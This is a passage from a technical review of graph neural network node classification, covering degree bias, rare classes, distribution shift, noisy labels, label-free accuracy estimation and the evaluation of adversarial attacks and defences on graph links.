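Of these papers, 58% have only one link, and they account for 69% of GAT's errors. Accuracy rises with degree up to degree 3. Beyond that, the groups are too small to show a trend. At degree 7, for example, a single paper changes the accuracy by seven percentage points.

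SHARP removed about a fifth of the errors on papers with one link and didn't lower the score for any group in the table. The table leaves out the best-connected papers, but the overall scores allow a rough estimate for them. If the test set had the usual 1,000 papers, SHARP got two or three more of the remaining 168 wrong than GAT did, which is too small a difference to count as harm. GRACE, an older method that contrasts altered copies of the graph, scored lower than GAT at every degree from 1 to 5, so contrastive training doesn't always help low-degree nodes.

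*Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning* (2025) sorts other remedies into three groups: adding or removing links, collecting information from further away, and changing how nodes combine their neighbours' information. Methods built for another purpose may leave degree bias in place. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found that models designed to withstand tampering with links were still less accurate on low-degree nodes in Cora and CiteSeer.

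The size of degree bias remains disputed. Ma, Deng and Mei divided test nodes in Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed into fifths by degree and found no clear trend in accuracy for most models. Guo and colleagues' 13-point gap on CiteSeer is hard to reconcile with that result, although they used different features, which a language model computed from each paper's text.

### Rare classes

Class imbalance affects any classifier, because most of the training loss comes from the common classes. Message passing adds to the problem. If 5% of accounts are fraudulent and accounts link regardless of class, a fraudulent account with ten links has 9.5 honest neighbours on average, and averaging pulls its representation towards theirs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) identifies this spread of influence as a special difficulty of graphs. The effect is smaller when nodes strongly tend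 to link to their own class.

Guo and colleagues created imbalance by removing training labels from the half of the classes with the fewest labels. At an imbalance ratio of 10, each of these rare classes had a tenth as many labels as the largest class. They measured recall, the percentage of a class's true members that the model finds. The table shows the GCN's average recall on Cora and on SportsFit, a product graph.

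| Imbalance ratio | Cora, common classes | Cora, rare classes | SportsFit, common classes | SportsFit, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.8 | 58.3 | 89.7 | 72.8 |
| 10 | 87.9 | 41.3 | 89.6 | 73.3 |
| 20 | 89.9 | 24.7 | 90.1 | 70.1 |

On Cora, the GCN lost more than half of its recall on rare classes while its recall on common classes rose. Its recall barely changed on SportsFit, possibly because the rare classes there still had plenty of labels. If so, the number of labels would matter more than the ratio between classes.

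The standard remedies give rare classes more weight or more examples. *GraphIFE* (2025) describes several:

- Reweighting makes each label from a rare class count for more in the loss.
- GraphSMOTE invents new nodes by blending the features of two nodes from the same rare class.
- GraphENS merges the neighbourhood of a rare node with that of a randomly chosen node.
- ReNode gives less weight to labelled nodes near the boundary between classes.

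Chen and He (2026), in *NodeImport*, instead choose training nodes by whether they improve performance on a small set with balanced classes.

Remedies such as reweighting could harm common classes. If one class has 90 labels and another has ten, reweighting makes each rare label count as much as nine common ones. A model that minimises the weighted error will then mislabel up to nine common nodes as rare if this avoids missing one rare node.

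The trade-off between recall on rare and common classes varies between models. On PubMed with a ratio of 20, the GCN had a recall of 99.2% on common classes and 12.4% on rare ones. UniGraph2, a model pre-trained on many graphs, reached 49.5% on rare classes but 80.0% on common ones. On Cora with the same ratio, LLaGA, which combines a graph with a language model, had a recall 12 points higher than the GCN's on rare classes and only two points lower on common ones. These models differ from the GCN in many ways, so the comparisons can't show how much a balancing method alone would reduce recall on common classes.

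### A false pattern in Questions

In *GNNXEMPLAR*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write plain-English rules that reproduce a trained GCN's predictions on the Questions dataset, where 97% of users belong to the active class. The rules agreed with the GCN on 92% of test users.

Inactive users in this graph mostly have active neighbours, but the rule for the inactive class described users whose neighbours were also inactive. Armgaan and colleagues then drew the neighbourhoods of inactive users twice, once with the true labels and once with the GCN's predictions. The comparison showed that the GCN had labelled the active neighbours as inactive. The rule therefore accurately described the model, which had learned a false homophilic pattern. The model's precision for inactive users was 0.68, so about a third of the users it called inactive were active.

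Armgaan and colleagues think class imbalance is the likely cause, because assuming that neighbours share a class works well when nearly all users are active. Platonov and colleagues' homophily measurements imply that about nine in ten links lead to an active user, whether the link starts from an active or an inactive user.

Class imbalance is one possible explanation, but Armgaan and colleagues didn't retrain the model on balanced labels to test it. Imbalance usually makes a model predict the rare class too rarely, but here the GCN predicted it for too many neighbours. Averaging could produce the same clusters without any imbalance, because neighbouring users share much of their input and tend to get the same prediction.

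### Distance from labelled nodes

Ma, Deng and Mei measure how well the training set represents each node. They average every node's features over two steps of links, then compute the distance between a node's averaged features and those of the most similar training node. A group's distance is the largest among its members.

Their theorem limits the error rate for any group of unlabelled nodes. With high probability, the rate is at most the sum of three parts:

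- the share of training nodes that the model gets wrong or only narrowly right;
- a penalty that grows with the group's distance, and grows faster if small changes in averaged features can change the label probabilities a lot;
- a penalty for large weights, which also grows with distance but shrinks as the training set gets larger.

The proof needs strong assumptions. For example, the test nodes in a group must divide evenly among the training nodes, with each test node close to only one of them. The network must also finish all its averaging before it starts classifying, which rules out GCN and GAT. Like the theorem on degree, the proof gives a smaller upper bound on error for groups nearer the training nodes, but doesn't show that their actual error is smaller.

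The experiments tested GCN and GAT, along with SGC and APPNP, which, unlike the first two, separate averaging from classification. Each of 40 trials used 20 training nodes per class and 1,000 test nodes, which Ma, Deng and Mei split into five equal groups by distance from the training nodes. Accuracy fell from the nearest group to the farthest for every network on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, except APPNP on Cora. Measuring distance as the number of links to the nearest training node gave a similar trend. Unlike local homophily, both measures can be calculated without labelling any test nodes.

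An MLP baseline, which ignores links, also did worse on nodes far from the training set. Linked papers tend to have similar features, so a paper far from the training set in the graph often has unusual text too. When Ma, Deng and Mei added noise to the features, the trend disappeared for the MLP on Cora and PubMed and weakened on CiteSeer, but it remained for the graph networks.

The position of the labels can bias a model toward one class even when every class has the same number of them. In another experiment, each class had 20 training nodes, which were in central positions for one class and peripheral positions for the others. The graph networks wrongly assigned many more nodes to the class with central training nodes, and the effect was much smaller for the MLP. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* calls this kind of problem topology imbalance.

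### Separating the causes

Low degree, rare classes and a lack of nearby training data often occur together. If 5% of nodes, chosen at random, have training labels, a node with one link has a 5% chance of having a labelled neighbour, and a node with 20 links has a 64% chance. Low-degree nodes therefore tend to be further from labels. They may also belong to different classes than high-degree nodes. Subramonian and colleagues found that the lowest-degree papers in CiteSeer were concentrated in a few topics, so part of any performance gap between low- and high-degree nodes there could arise because some topics are harder to classify. Ness and colleagues adjusted for class to address the same problem with local homophily, and on Roman-empire the adjustment partly reversed the original pattern.

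An experiment can separate the properties by changing one of them and holding the others as steady as possible.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Low degree | The number of links each test node has | Its class, local homophily and distance from labels |
| Rare class | The weight of each class in the training loss | The labelled nodes and all links |
| Distance from labels | Which nodes have labels | The number of labels per class and the test nodes |

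The imbalance experiment by Guo and colleagues does not meet this standard, because deleting labels from a class also leaves its remaining members further from the nearest label. Reweighting the loss to mimic the same imbalance, while keeping every label, would show how much of the drop in recall came from the greater distance.

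## Graphs that change after training, and wrong training labels

All the failures described so far can occur in a static graph. But most deployed models work on graphs that change as authors post new papers or customers open new accounts, so the data can come to differ from the training data (a distribution shift).

### Shifts in features, links and labels

Let $X$ stand for everything the model receives about a node, including the links and features around it, and let $Y$ be the node's label. Their joint probability is

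$$P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X).$$

*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for distribution shift on graphs, separates covariate shift from concept shift. A covariate shift changes $P(X)$, the mix of inputs, but the same input keeps the same label. A concept shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$, so the same input now has a different label. On a graph, the inputs can change through the features or the links, which makes three kinds of shift in all.

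| What changes | Example in an archive of papers | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Titles mention methods that did not exist during training | Yes, by comparing old and new features |
| Links | New papers have had little time to collect citations | Yes, by comparing degrees and similar statistics |
| Relation between inputs and labels | Moderators move a topic to a different subject area | No |

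A visible shift may or may not cause errors. In the five-paper graph, the model classifies C correctly only because C is linked to A. If A cites C only a year after C's release, the model misclassifies C for that first year.

Some changes belong to more than one row. If machine-learning papers start citing papers on operating systems, a tester can notice that linked papers have less similar text than before. But the same neighbourhood now also points to a different label, and only labels can show by how much. (Attackers may change a graph on purpose too, which calls for other tests.)

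### Why later data are harder

A random split gives the training and test sets the same mix of old and new nodes, so it hides any change over time. The standard split of ogbn-arxiv uses dates instead. Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) that older papers have had more time to gather citations, so a split by date is partly a split by popularity. In *SCL-GNN* (2026), every method lost some accuracy on the arXiv papers as the time between training and test papers grew.

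*GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) measured the effect of time on industrial data by comparing three set-ups, each with half of the nodes for training and a quarter for testing. The first split the nodes randomly, the second split them by date, and the third used the same date split in an inductive setting.

The table gives percentage accuracy on two of their datasets. In hm-categories, each node is an H&M product, links connect products that the same customers often buy, and the label is one of 21 product categories. In pokec-regions, each node is a user of a social network, and the label is one of 183 regions. LightGBM is a decision-tree method that ignores the links.

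| Dataset | Model | Random split | Split by date | By date, later nodes absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hm-categories | LightGBM | 47.3 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| hm-categories | GCN | 73.4 | 56.9 | 47.1 |
| hm-categories | GAT | 79.2 | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| pokec-regions | LightGBM | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| pokec-regions | GCN | 35.1 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| pokec-regions | GAT | 46.7 | 20.4 | 13.4 |

Splitting the H&M products by date lowered LightGBM's score by 15 points and the GCN's by 16, so much of the drop probably has nothing to do with links. On Pokec, LightGBM had almost no accuracy to lose, but the GCN lost two-thirds of its accuracy, so the links must be involved. Removing the later nodes from training lowered the GCN's score on the H&M products by another ten points but lowered GAT's by only two. A transductive test can therefore overstate one architecture's performance more than another's.

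On web-fraud, a graph of nearly three million websites, average precision fell from 15.6 to 4.9 for the GCN and from 20.5 to 16.0 for GraphSAGE when the split was by date. Average precision is high when a model ranks fraudulent sites above honest ones. But fraud was also rarer in the later data, at 0.15% of test sites instead of 0.66%. Each fraudulent site was therefore ranked against over four times as many honest ones, which alone can divide average precision by up to 4.4. The GCN's score fell by a factor of 3.2 and GraphSAGE's by 1.3, so these drops aren't evidence that either model got worse at recognising fraud.

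### Benchmarks that create a shift

Many datasets have no dates, so researchers create shifts from other properties. The GOOD benchmark contains 11 datasets, five of them for node classification. Gui and colleagues create a covariate shift by sorting the nodes on a property such as year or degree and putting different ranges in the training and test sets. They create a concept shift by selecting nodes so that the property is associated with different labels in the training and test sets. They acknowledge that this selection also changes the mix of inputs.

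The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy on the arXiv papers. The last two columns show results for GroupDRO, which Ness and colleagues used for retraining, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two nodes and their labels. Both training methods are meant to help with shift.

| Property and shift | Unshifted test papers | Shifted test papers | Shifted, GroupDRO | Shifted, Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
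| Year, covariate | 72.69 | 71.08 | 71.15 | 71.34 |
| Year, concept | 74.76 | 67.32 | 67.45 | 64.84 |
| Degree, covariate | 77.47 | 58.91 | 59.08 | 57.60 |
| Degree, concept | 75.27 | 62.99 | 62.88 | 61.28 |

The drop is 18.6 points under the covariate shift in degree and 1.6 points under the shift in year. Guo and colleagues use the same degree-based design in their 2026 benchmark, training on the best-connected 60% of nodes and testing on the least-connected 20%. The degree drop overstates the effect of the shift, because papers with few links tend to be harder to classify even for a model trained on many such papers. A cleaner test would train a second model on papers of every degree and compare both models on the same low-degree papers.

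A 2023 study by Bazhenov and colleagues has the same limitation but covers more kinds of change in the links. Bazhenov and colleagues ranked the nodes of eight homophilic graphs by a structural property, trained models on nodes from one half of the ranking, and tested them on the far end of the other half.

| Shift | Training nodes | Average drop in accuracy | Largest drop | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
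| Popularity | Important nodes, by PageRank | 4.4% | 10.0% | 81.4 |
| Locality | Nodes close to one important node | 13.6% | 30.9% | 85.7 |
| Density | Nodes whose neighbours often link to one another | 5.5% | 17.1% | 52.1 |

The locality split was usually the hardest. In a homophilic graph, one region is likely to contain far more nodes from some classes than from others, so this split probably changes the class proportions as well. It also puts the test nodes far from any labeled node, which Ma, Deng and Mei linked to lower accuracy.

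The detection score is the percentage chance that the model is less certain about a random shifted node than about a random unshifted one. For density it was close to 50, the score of a coin toss, and on four graphs it was below 50, meaning that the model tended to be more certain about the shifted nodes. The shift is still easy to find without labels. If a node has degree $d$ and $\gamma$ links among its neighbours, its density is

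$$c = \frac{2\gamma}{d(d-1)},$$

which a tester can calculate from the graph alone. Low uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

### Do methods built for shift beat ordinary training?

Gui and colleagues compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on shifted data, and most performed about the same. On the two covariate splits of the arXiv papers, no alternative gained more than 0.3 points, and one ran out of memory. Mixup had the best result on 6 of the 14 shifted node-classification splits, including a gain of 3.3 points on a graph of Twitch users, but it lost up to 2.5 points on the arXiv papers.

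In the 2023 study, Mixup and a plain ensemble (several ordinary models with averaged predictions) generally ranked above three more elaborate methods for handling shift. Mixup ranked higher still on unshifted nodes, so it seems to improve classification in general, and little of its advantage may be specific to shift. Bazhenov and colleagues also tried a simpler design with fewer graph layers and skip connections. This design usually improved accuracy on shifted nodes, but on all seven graphs in that comparison it made popularity shifts harder to detect from the model's uncertainty.

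Papers on newer methods report gains, often on shifts that researchers created. *CGRL* (2026) calls GOOD a standard testbed, and *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) uses GOOD's concept-shift splits. *SCL-GNN* beat competing methods on Cora and PubMed after the features were artificially changed. *Freeze, Prompt, and Adapt* (2025) adapts a fixed model to a new graph without using labels from that graph. It improved on the unadapted model, but in node classification it generally came second to a method that had labels from the new data.

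For industrial graphs, Bazhenov and colleagues recommend retraining often on recent data. This requires recent labels, but it can also help with concept shift, which methods that adapt without labels cannot detect directly.

### How a wrong training label spreads

Retraining brings its own risk, since some of the new labels will be wrong. A GCN doesn't send labels along links, so a wrong one spreads indirectly:

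1. Training compares the label with a prediction that depends on the features of the node and its neighbours.
2. To reduce the mismatch, training adjusts the shared weights so that similar neighbourhoods point to the wrong class.
3. Nearby nodes have similar neighbourhoods, so their predictions move towards the wrong class too.

The same similarity can also reduce the effect of wrong labels. If several labelled nodes have nearly identical representations, the model can hardly give them different answers, so it tends to predict their majority label. If there are two classes and each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of three labels is wrong 22% of the time, the majority of five 16% and the majority of nine 10%. In Cora's usual split, only about 5% of the papers have training labels, so such groups are small. A flexible model that trains for long enough may also memorise the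 wrong labels instead of following the majority.

The pattern of label errors matters as much as their number. *NoisyGL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested two patterns. Uniform noise changes a label to any other class at random, while pair noise always changes a given class to the same wrong class. With seven classes and 40% noise, both leave 60% of a class's labels correct. Uniform noise spreads the remaining 40% across six wrong classes, under 7% each, while pair noise puts it all in one. The correct label stops being the most common at about 86% uniform noise or 50% pair noise.

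Wang and colleagues did find that pair noise was more harmful. They tested 17 methods for handling wrong labels on eight datasets, with noise in the training and validation labels but not in the test labels. Most of the seven general-purpose methods did no better than an ordinary GCN. On most datasets, at least one of the ten methods designed for graphs beat the GCN, but none did on Flickr, a strongly heterophilic graph. One of these ten methods took 2,946 times as long as the GCN on DBLP, a network of authors.

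They also compared unlabelled nodes that had a correctly labelled neighbour, a wrongly labelled neighbour, or no labelled neighbour. The harm from wrong labels spread through the links, especially in sparse graphs. This fits the majority argument, because a node in a sparse graph has fewer correct labels nearby to outweigh a wrong one.

### Is shift worse than label noise?

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, concluded that graph neural networks tolerate moderate label noise but collapse under severe feature shift. Their models predicted a number for each of 500 synthetic nodes rather than classifying the nodes. Each node had six random features and links to the five nodes most like it, and its target was a weighted sum of its features plus a little noise. They used eleven real ecological datasets to help set realistic ranges, but didn't train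 any models on them.

In the noise experiment, Yan and colleagues added random errors of three strengths to between 0% and 100% of the training targets. These are the results for a small GCN at the highest strength.

| Share of noisy targets | 0% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 3.49 | 3.65 | 4.69 | 5.02 | 5.23 |

The abstract describes a sharp deterioration after about 50% noise, while the results section calls the decline "gradual rather than abrupt". The numbers fit a gradual decline. The largest drop in the table is between 30% and 40% noise, and even that is about the size of the variation between runs.

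In their shift experiment, Yan and colleagues moved the average features by about five standard deviations. The small GCN's error rose from 2.8 to 691, and errors across four models grew by factors of 48 to 316. They acknowledge that they tested no intermediate shifts, so the experiment can't show whether performance declines abruptly.

The factors also exaggerate the damage. If all six features move in the same direction, the true targets move by about 45 on average, and a model that kept predicting the old average would have a squared error of around 2,000. A classification error rate can't grow like this because it can't exceed 100%. The correlation between predictions and targets fell by 73% to 89%. This is better evidence of real failure because moving all the targets by the same amount doesn't change the correlation.

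The two conditions also differed in severity. The noise had a mean of zero, so averaging could cancel much of it, which it couldn't do with pair noise. The shift was far larger than many that occur naturally. The experiment shows that an extreme shift can do more harm than unbiased noise, but it doesn't show whether shifts or wrong labels are the greater danger for node classification.

### Estimating accuracy on an unlabelled graph

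When a model moves to a new graph, the first question is how accurate it still is. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GNNEvaluator*, try to answer it without any labels from the new graph:

1. Take a labelled part of the training graph and make hundreds of altered copies, for example by deleting links or hiding features.
2. Run the fixed model on each copy and record its true accuracy.
3. Measure how similar the model's representations of the copy's nodes are to those of the training nodes.
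4. Train a second network to predict the accuracy from these similarities and the copy's links.
5. Apply the second network to the new graph.

They tested this on three citation networks with the same six subjects, training on one network and estimating accuracy on another. The average error for each of the six pairs ranged from 6.8 to 16.4 percentage points, with an overall average of 10.9. The best single result had an error of 2.5 points and the worst 29.8. A simpler method, which counts how many predictions exceed a confidence threshold, had an average error of 23.0 points. An error of 11 points is still large, since a tester could do about as well by labelling ten random nodes.

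GNNEvaluator needs the training graph, which may be private. *Online GNN Evaluation Under Test-time Graph Distribution Shifts* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor, LeBed, that doesn't need it. LeBed trains a new copy of the model on the new graph, using the old model's predictions as labels, and measures how far the new weights end up from the old ones. A larger distance suggests more errors.

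The distance is mainly useful for ranking graphs by likely error, because it is not an accuracy figure. Its average rank correlation with the true error was 0.76 on Cora with altered features and 0.56 on ogbn-arxiv over time. The ogbn-arxiv average includes an MLP baseline at 0.87, and the four graph neural networks alone averaged 0.49. Simple confidence scores were less consistent. On Amazon Photo, a graph of products, the correlation between average confidence and error was −0.55 for a GCN and 0.94 for another graph neural network.

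Label-free accuracy estimates can also fail badly. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, made one estimate from a confidence threshold and another from how often predictions changed after small alterations to the inputs, then used the lower of the two. The second estimate misses mistakes that the model repeats on the altered inputs. On Amazon-ratings with noisier features, the method estimated 81% accuracy when the true accuracy was 38%.

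Both GNNEvaluator and LeBed assume that the new graph has the same classes and that only the inputs have shifted. GNNEvaluator also depends on its altered copies resembling real changes. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) covers the related problem of estimating what share of unlabelled nodes belongs to each class, which could reveal a change like the falling fraud rate in web-fraud. But if moderators redefine a subject while the papers and citations stay the same, none of these estimates will change, however many predictions have become wrong.

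## Deliberate changes to edges and features

People can also change a graph on purpose. A fraudster might send small payments to honest accounts so that their own account looks honest. Researchers imitate such changes to find out how small a change can make a correct prediction wrong.

### What a robustness test has to specify

Four details determine what the result of such a test means.

- The timing. Evasion changes the graph after training, so the model's weights stay fixed. Poisoning changes it before training, so the model learns from the altered graph.
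- The target. A local test tries to change the prediction for one chosen node. A global test tries to lower accuracy across all the test nodes.
- The budget. This is usually a number of links that the tester may add or remove. It can be a fixed count, a share of the target's degree or a share of all the links in the graph.
- The tester's knowledge. A white-box tester has the data and the model's weights. A grey-box tester has the data and some labels but not the model, and practises on a stand-in, usually a GCN. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

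Many researchers have proposed defences, which are models or training methods meant to resist these changes. An adaptive attack is a test designed with full knowledge of the defence.

Each test is a search for the most damaging change within the budget. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, $A'$ the altered one, $X$ the features, $y$ the labels and $f_\theta$ a model with weights $\theta$. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write poisoning with a budget of $\Delta$ links as

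$$\max_{A' :\, \|A'-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A', X),\, y\big).$$

The term $\|A'-A\|_0$ counts the matrix entries that differ, and its limit is $2\Delta$ because every link appears in the matrix twice. The function $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ grows as the predictions get worse. Evasion differs only in that training uses the original $A$, so $\theta^*$ doesn't depend on the change. Poisoning takes more computation to test, since each candidate change would in principle need a new training run.

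Cora's 2,708 papers allow about 3.7 million single edge changes and 6.7 trillion pairs of changes, so testing every combination becomes infeasible as the number of allowed changes grows. If a search finds a damaging change, the prediction is not robust, but if it finds none, a better search might still find one. Measured robustness is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, and only a certificate (a proof that no allowed change can alter the prediction) gives a lower limit.

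### Why well-connected nodes take more changes

The two-class example with features +1 and −1 shows how degree affects the number of changes a tester needs. Take a +1 node with $d$ neighbours, all of its own class, and add $k$ links to −1 nodes. The plain average over the node and its neighbours becomes

$$\frac{1 + d - k}{d + 1 + k},$$

which is negative only if $k > d+1$. A node with one neighbour needs three opposing links, a node with four needs six, and a node with 20 needs 22. Removing links is no cheaper, because each same-class link removed lowers the numerator by 1, exactly as each opposing link added does.

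A higher degree protects a node only if more than half of its neighbours share its class. When a share $h$ of its $d$ neighbours do (its local homophily), the numerator starts at $1 + d(2h-1)$. A node with 20 links and a local homophily of 0.6 therefore starts at 5, and its prediction flips after six changes, the same as for a node with four neighbours, all of its own class.

Which nodes appear most robust also depends on whether the budget is a fixed number of changes or a share of each node's degree. With a fixed budget of five changes, a tester could flip nodes with up to three same-class neighbours and none with more. Relative to degree, nodes with fewer neighbours are harder to flip. The node with one neighbour withstands changes equal to 200% of its degree, while the node with 20 flips at 110%.

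A real model's prediction often flips after fewer changes than this. Features vary in strength, so one neighbour with a feature of −8 outweighs several at +1. A GCN also gives extra weight to neighbours with few links. In the five-paper graph, deleting a single link changed the prediction for paper C.

### Testing defences with full knowledge of them

Mujkanovic and colleagues changed how researchers judge defences. They classified 49 published defences by strategy. Before running any experiments, they chose seven to test that covered the main strategies, usually picking the most cited example of each.

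Some of the seven defences repair the graph before training. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. Others change the training, as GRAND does by randomly blanking out features and teaching the model to make consistent predictions anyway. A third group, which includes GNNGuard, changes the architecture. GNNGuard filters out dissimilar neighbours during message passing.

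Almost all papers that proposed defences tested them with changes designed for an ordinary GCN. Those changes tend to add links between dissimilar nodes, and Jaccard-GCN deletes such links. The defence therefore looks strong, but a tester who knows about the filter will consider only links that pass it. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to produce a first successful test of Jaccard-GCN. They took three days for SVD-GCN, which keeps only the broad pattern of the links.

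They ran local and global tests, with both evasion and poisoning, on CiteSeer and on Cora ML, a version of Cora. To be fair to the defences, they first retuned each one, and the undefended GCN, to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy. For the global tests, they plotted the model's accuracy under the strongest test at each budget and measured robustness as the area between that line and the accuracy of an MLP baseline. The MLP doesn't use the graph, so it would be the better defence once a model's accuracy falls below that baseline.

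The adaptive tests lowered measured robustness by about 40% on average. In the global tests, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% after changes to 2% of the links. GRAND and a defence that replaces averaging with a kind of median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than originally reported.

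The study shows that a defence's success against changes designed for a different model is poor evidence of robustness. Later studies took up this point, including *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024), which cites it as a reason for designing a separate adaptive test for each model examined. The study can't show that no defence works, because it covered only seven defences on two small citation networks and left out adversarial training, in which a model trains on altered graphs.

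### A benchmark with over 453,000 experiments

Other parts of a test can distort the result just as much. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran over 453,000 experiments on six datasets to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. They tuned every model on validation data before testing it, as a developer would, and used several random splits.

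Ngo and colleagues also chose target nodes differently. Testers usually took 40 correctly classified nodes: the ten with the largest margins (the true class's lead over the next class), the ten with the smallest, and 20 at random. Most nodes in these graphs have few links, so this selection included few well-connected ones. Ngo and colleagues used 50 correctly classified nodes, ten from each of five groups: highest degree, lowest degree, largest margin, smallest margin and random.

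The comparison included six published attack methods and a naive baseline, which picks links using only the nodes' degrees and features, without a model or optimisation. The table shows the percentage of target nodes misclassified when one link is added or removed after training.

| Dataset | GCN, naive baseline | GCN, strongest method | GNNGuard, naive baseline | GNNGuard, strongest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
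| Cora | 13.2 | 32.1 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| CiteSeer | 15.2 | 34.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| PubMed | 10.9 | 35.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Each figure comes from 750 trials (50 targets, five splits and three training runs per split), so the strongest method misled the GCN on Cora in 241 of them. A fifth of the targets were the papers closest to the boundary between classes, and misleading the GCN on those alone would give a rate of 20%. The result therefore doesn't mean that changing one link would cause an error on a third of all papers in Cora.

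High-degree targets were much harder to attack, as expected from the averaging example. When Ngo and colleagues poisoned the three citation networks in the table, undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets. The older way of choosing targets therefore made attacks look more effective than they are on well-connected nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues set local budgets in proportion to degree and found that the number of changes needed usually rose in proportion to degree as well. The difference can't be explained by the higher error rates that low-degree nodes often have on unaltered graphs, because these targets were all correctly classified before the attacks.

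Results also depended heavily on the choice of method. On squirrel, one change misled the GCN on 1.9% of targets with Nettack, a widely used method, and on 69.9% with another. A tester who had used only Nettack would have thought this model almost unbreakable. (The versions of squirrel and chameleon in the benchmark still contain the duplicate pages, so these figures say little about heterophilic graphs in general.)

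A high robustness score can be misleading. On the chameleon dataset, no attack method made GNNGuard misclassify any target, because GNNGuard had deleted every link in the graph. Changes to links can't affect a model that ignores them. The test didn't measure the accuracy lost by ignoring links, because it used only correctly classified targets.

In most of the comparisons, poisoning caused slightly more target nodes to be misclassified than evasion did. Some of the difference may come from retraining itself, since two training runs on the same graph can classify nodes near the decision boundary differently. A tester could check this by retraining on the unaltered graph and counting how many targets are classified differently.

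Running time is also a limit. On ogbn-arxiv, only the naive baseline and two of the six published methods could finish within 120 hours. The stronger of the two published methods made the GCN misclassify 37% of targets with one change and 59% with five.

### Why GNNGuard did well in one study and not the other

GNNGuard was one of the seven defences in the earlier study. Its low figures in the new benchmark are compatible with that study's results because the two studies tested different things. Ngo and colleagues assumed that neither side knows the other's model or strategy, and explicitly left out attacks tailored to each defence. Most of their attack methods used a stand-in model to choose a change, then applied that change to GNNGuard.

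The table contains a sign of this. The strongest method made the GCN misclassify two to three times as many targets as the naive baseline did. Against GNNGuard, the baseline matched or beat every published method on CiteSeer and PubMed. This is probably because methods optimised on an ordinary model choose links between dissimilar nodes, which GNNGuard filters out, rather than because careful optimisation is worthless against GNNGuard.

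Ngo and colleagues ran one method directly against the defended models and report only marginal differences from the version that used a stand-in model. This is weak evidence that GNNGuard would withstand determined testing, because Mujkanovic and colleagues had to adapt their tests to each defence before the tests succeeded. GNNGuard seems useful against someone who doesn't know it is there. The studies agree more about GRAND, which kept some advantage in the adaptive tests and was the second-best defence on the benchmark's citation networks.

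### Does the change alter the true label?

All these tests assume that a node's true label stays the same after the change, but this is hard to check by eye on a graph. Changing a few links may be enough to replace a node's whole neighbourhood.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) examine this assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, using a reference classifier whose predictions they treat as correct. If the model and the reference classifier agree on the unaltered graph, a change to the graph has four possible outcomes.

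| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference keeps its answer | Robust | Adversarial example |
| Reference changes its answer | Over-robust | Justified change |

An ordinary robustness test counts both outcomes in the first column as successes. Some of these successes are over-robustness, meaning that the model's prediction stayed the same after a change that should have changed it.

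Real graphs have no perfect reference classifier, so Gosch and colleagues generated random two-class graphs for which they could calculate the most likely label of any node. Each graph had 1,000 nodes, with about as many same-class and different-class links per node as Cora. They varied the distance between the two classes' features, measured in standard deviations. The last three columns give the percentage of nodes whose most likely label changed after they gained the number of links to the other class shown in the column heading.

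| Distance between classes | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and links | One link | Three links | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 9.1 |

When the features carry little information, three new links change the most likely label of about half the nodes. Adding two more links than a node already has, the number that flips a node in the averaging example, changes the most likely label of nearly all of them. Tests with large budgets are therefore doubtful wherever the links matter. Some of the local tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed twice as many changes as the target had links, so their results at small budgets are safer. The single-link results for the GCN on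 Cora are harder to dismiss, because the strongest test misled the GCN on 32% of its targets, while one link changed the most likely label of at most 14% of nodes in any of the synthetic graphs.

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues first average, over the test nodes, the number of changes that the model withstands relative to each node's degree. They call this $R(f)$. They then compute $R(f,g)$, which counts only changes that leave the reference $g$ with the same answer. The over-robust share is

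$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

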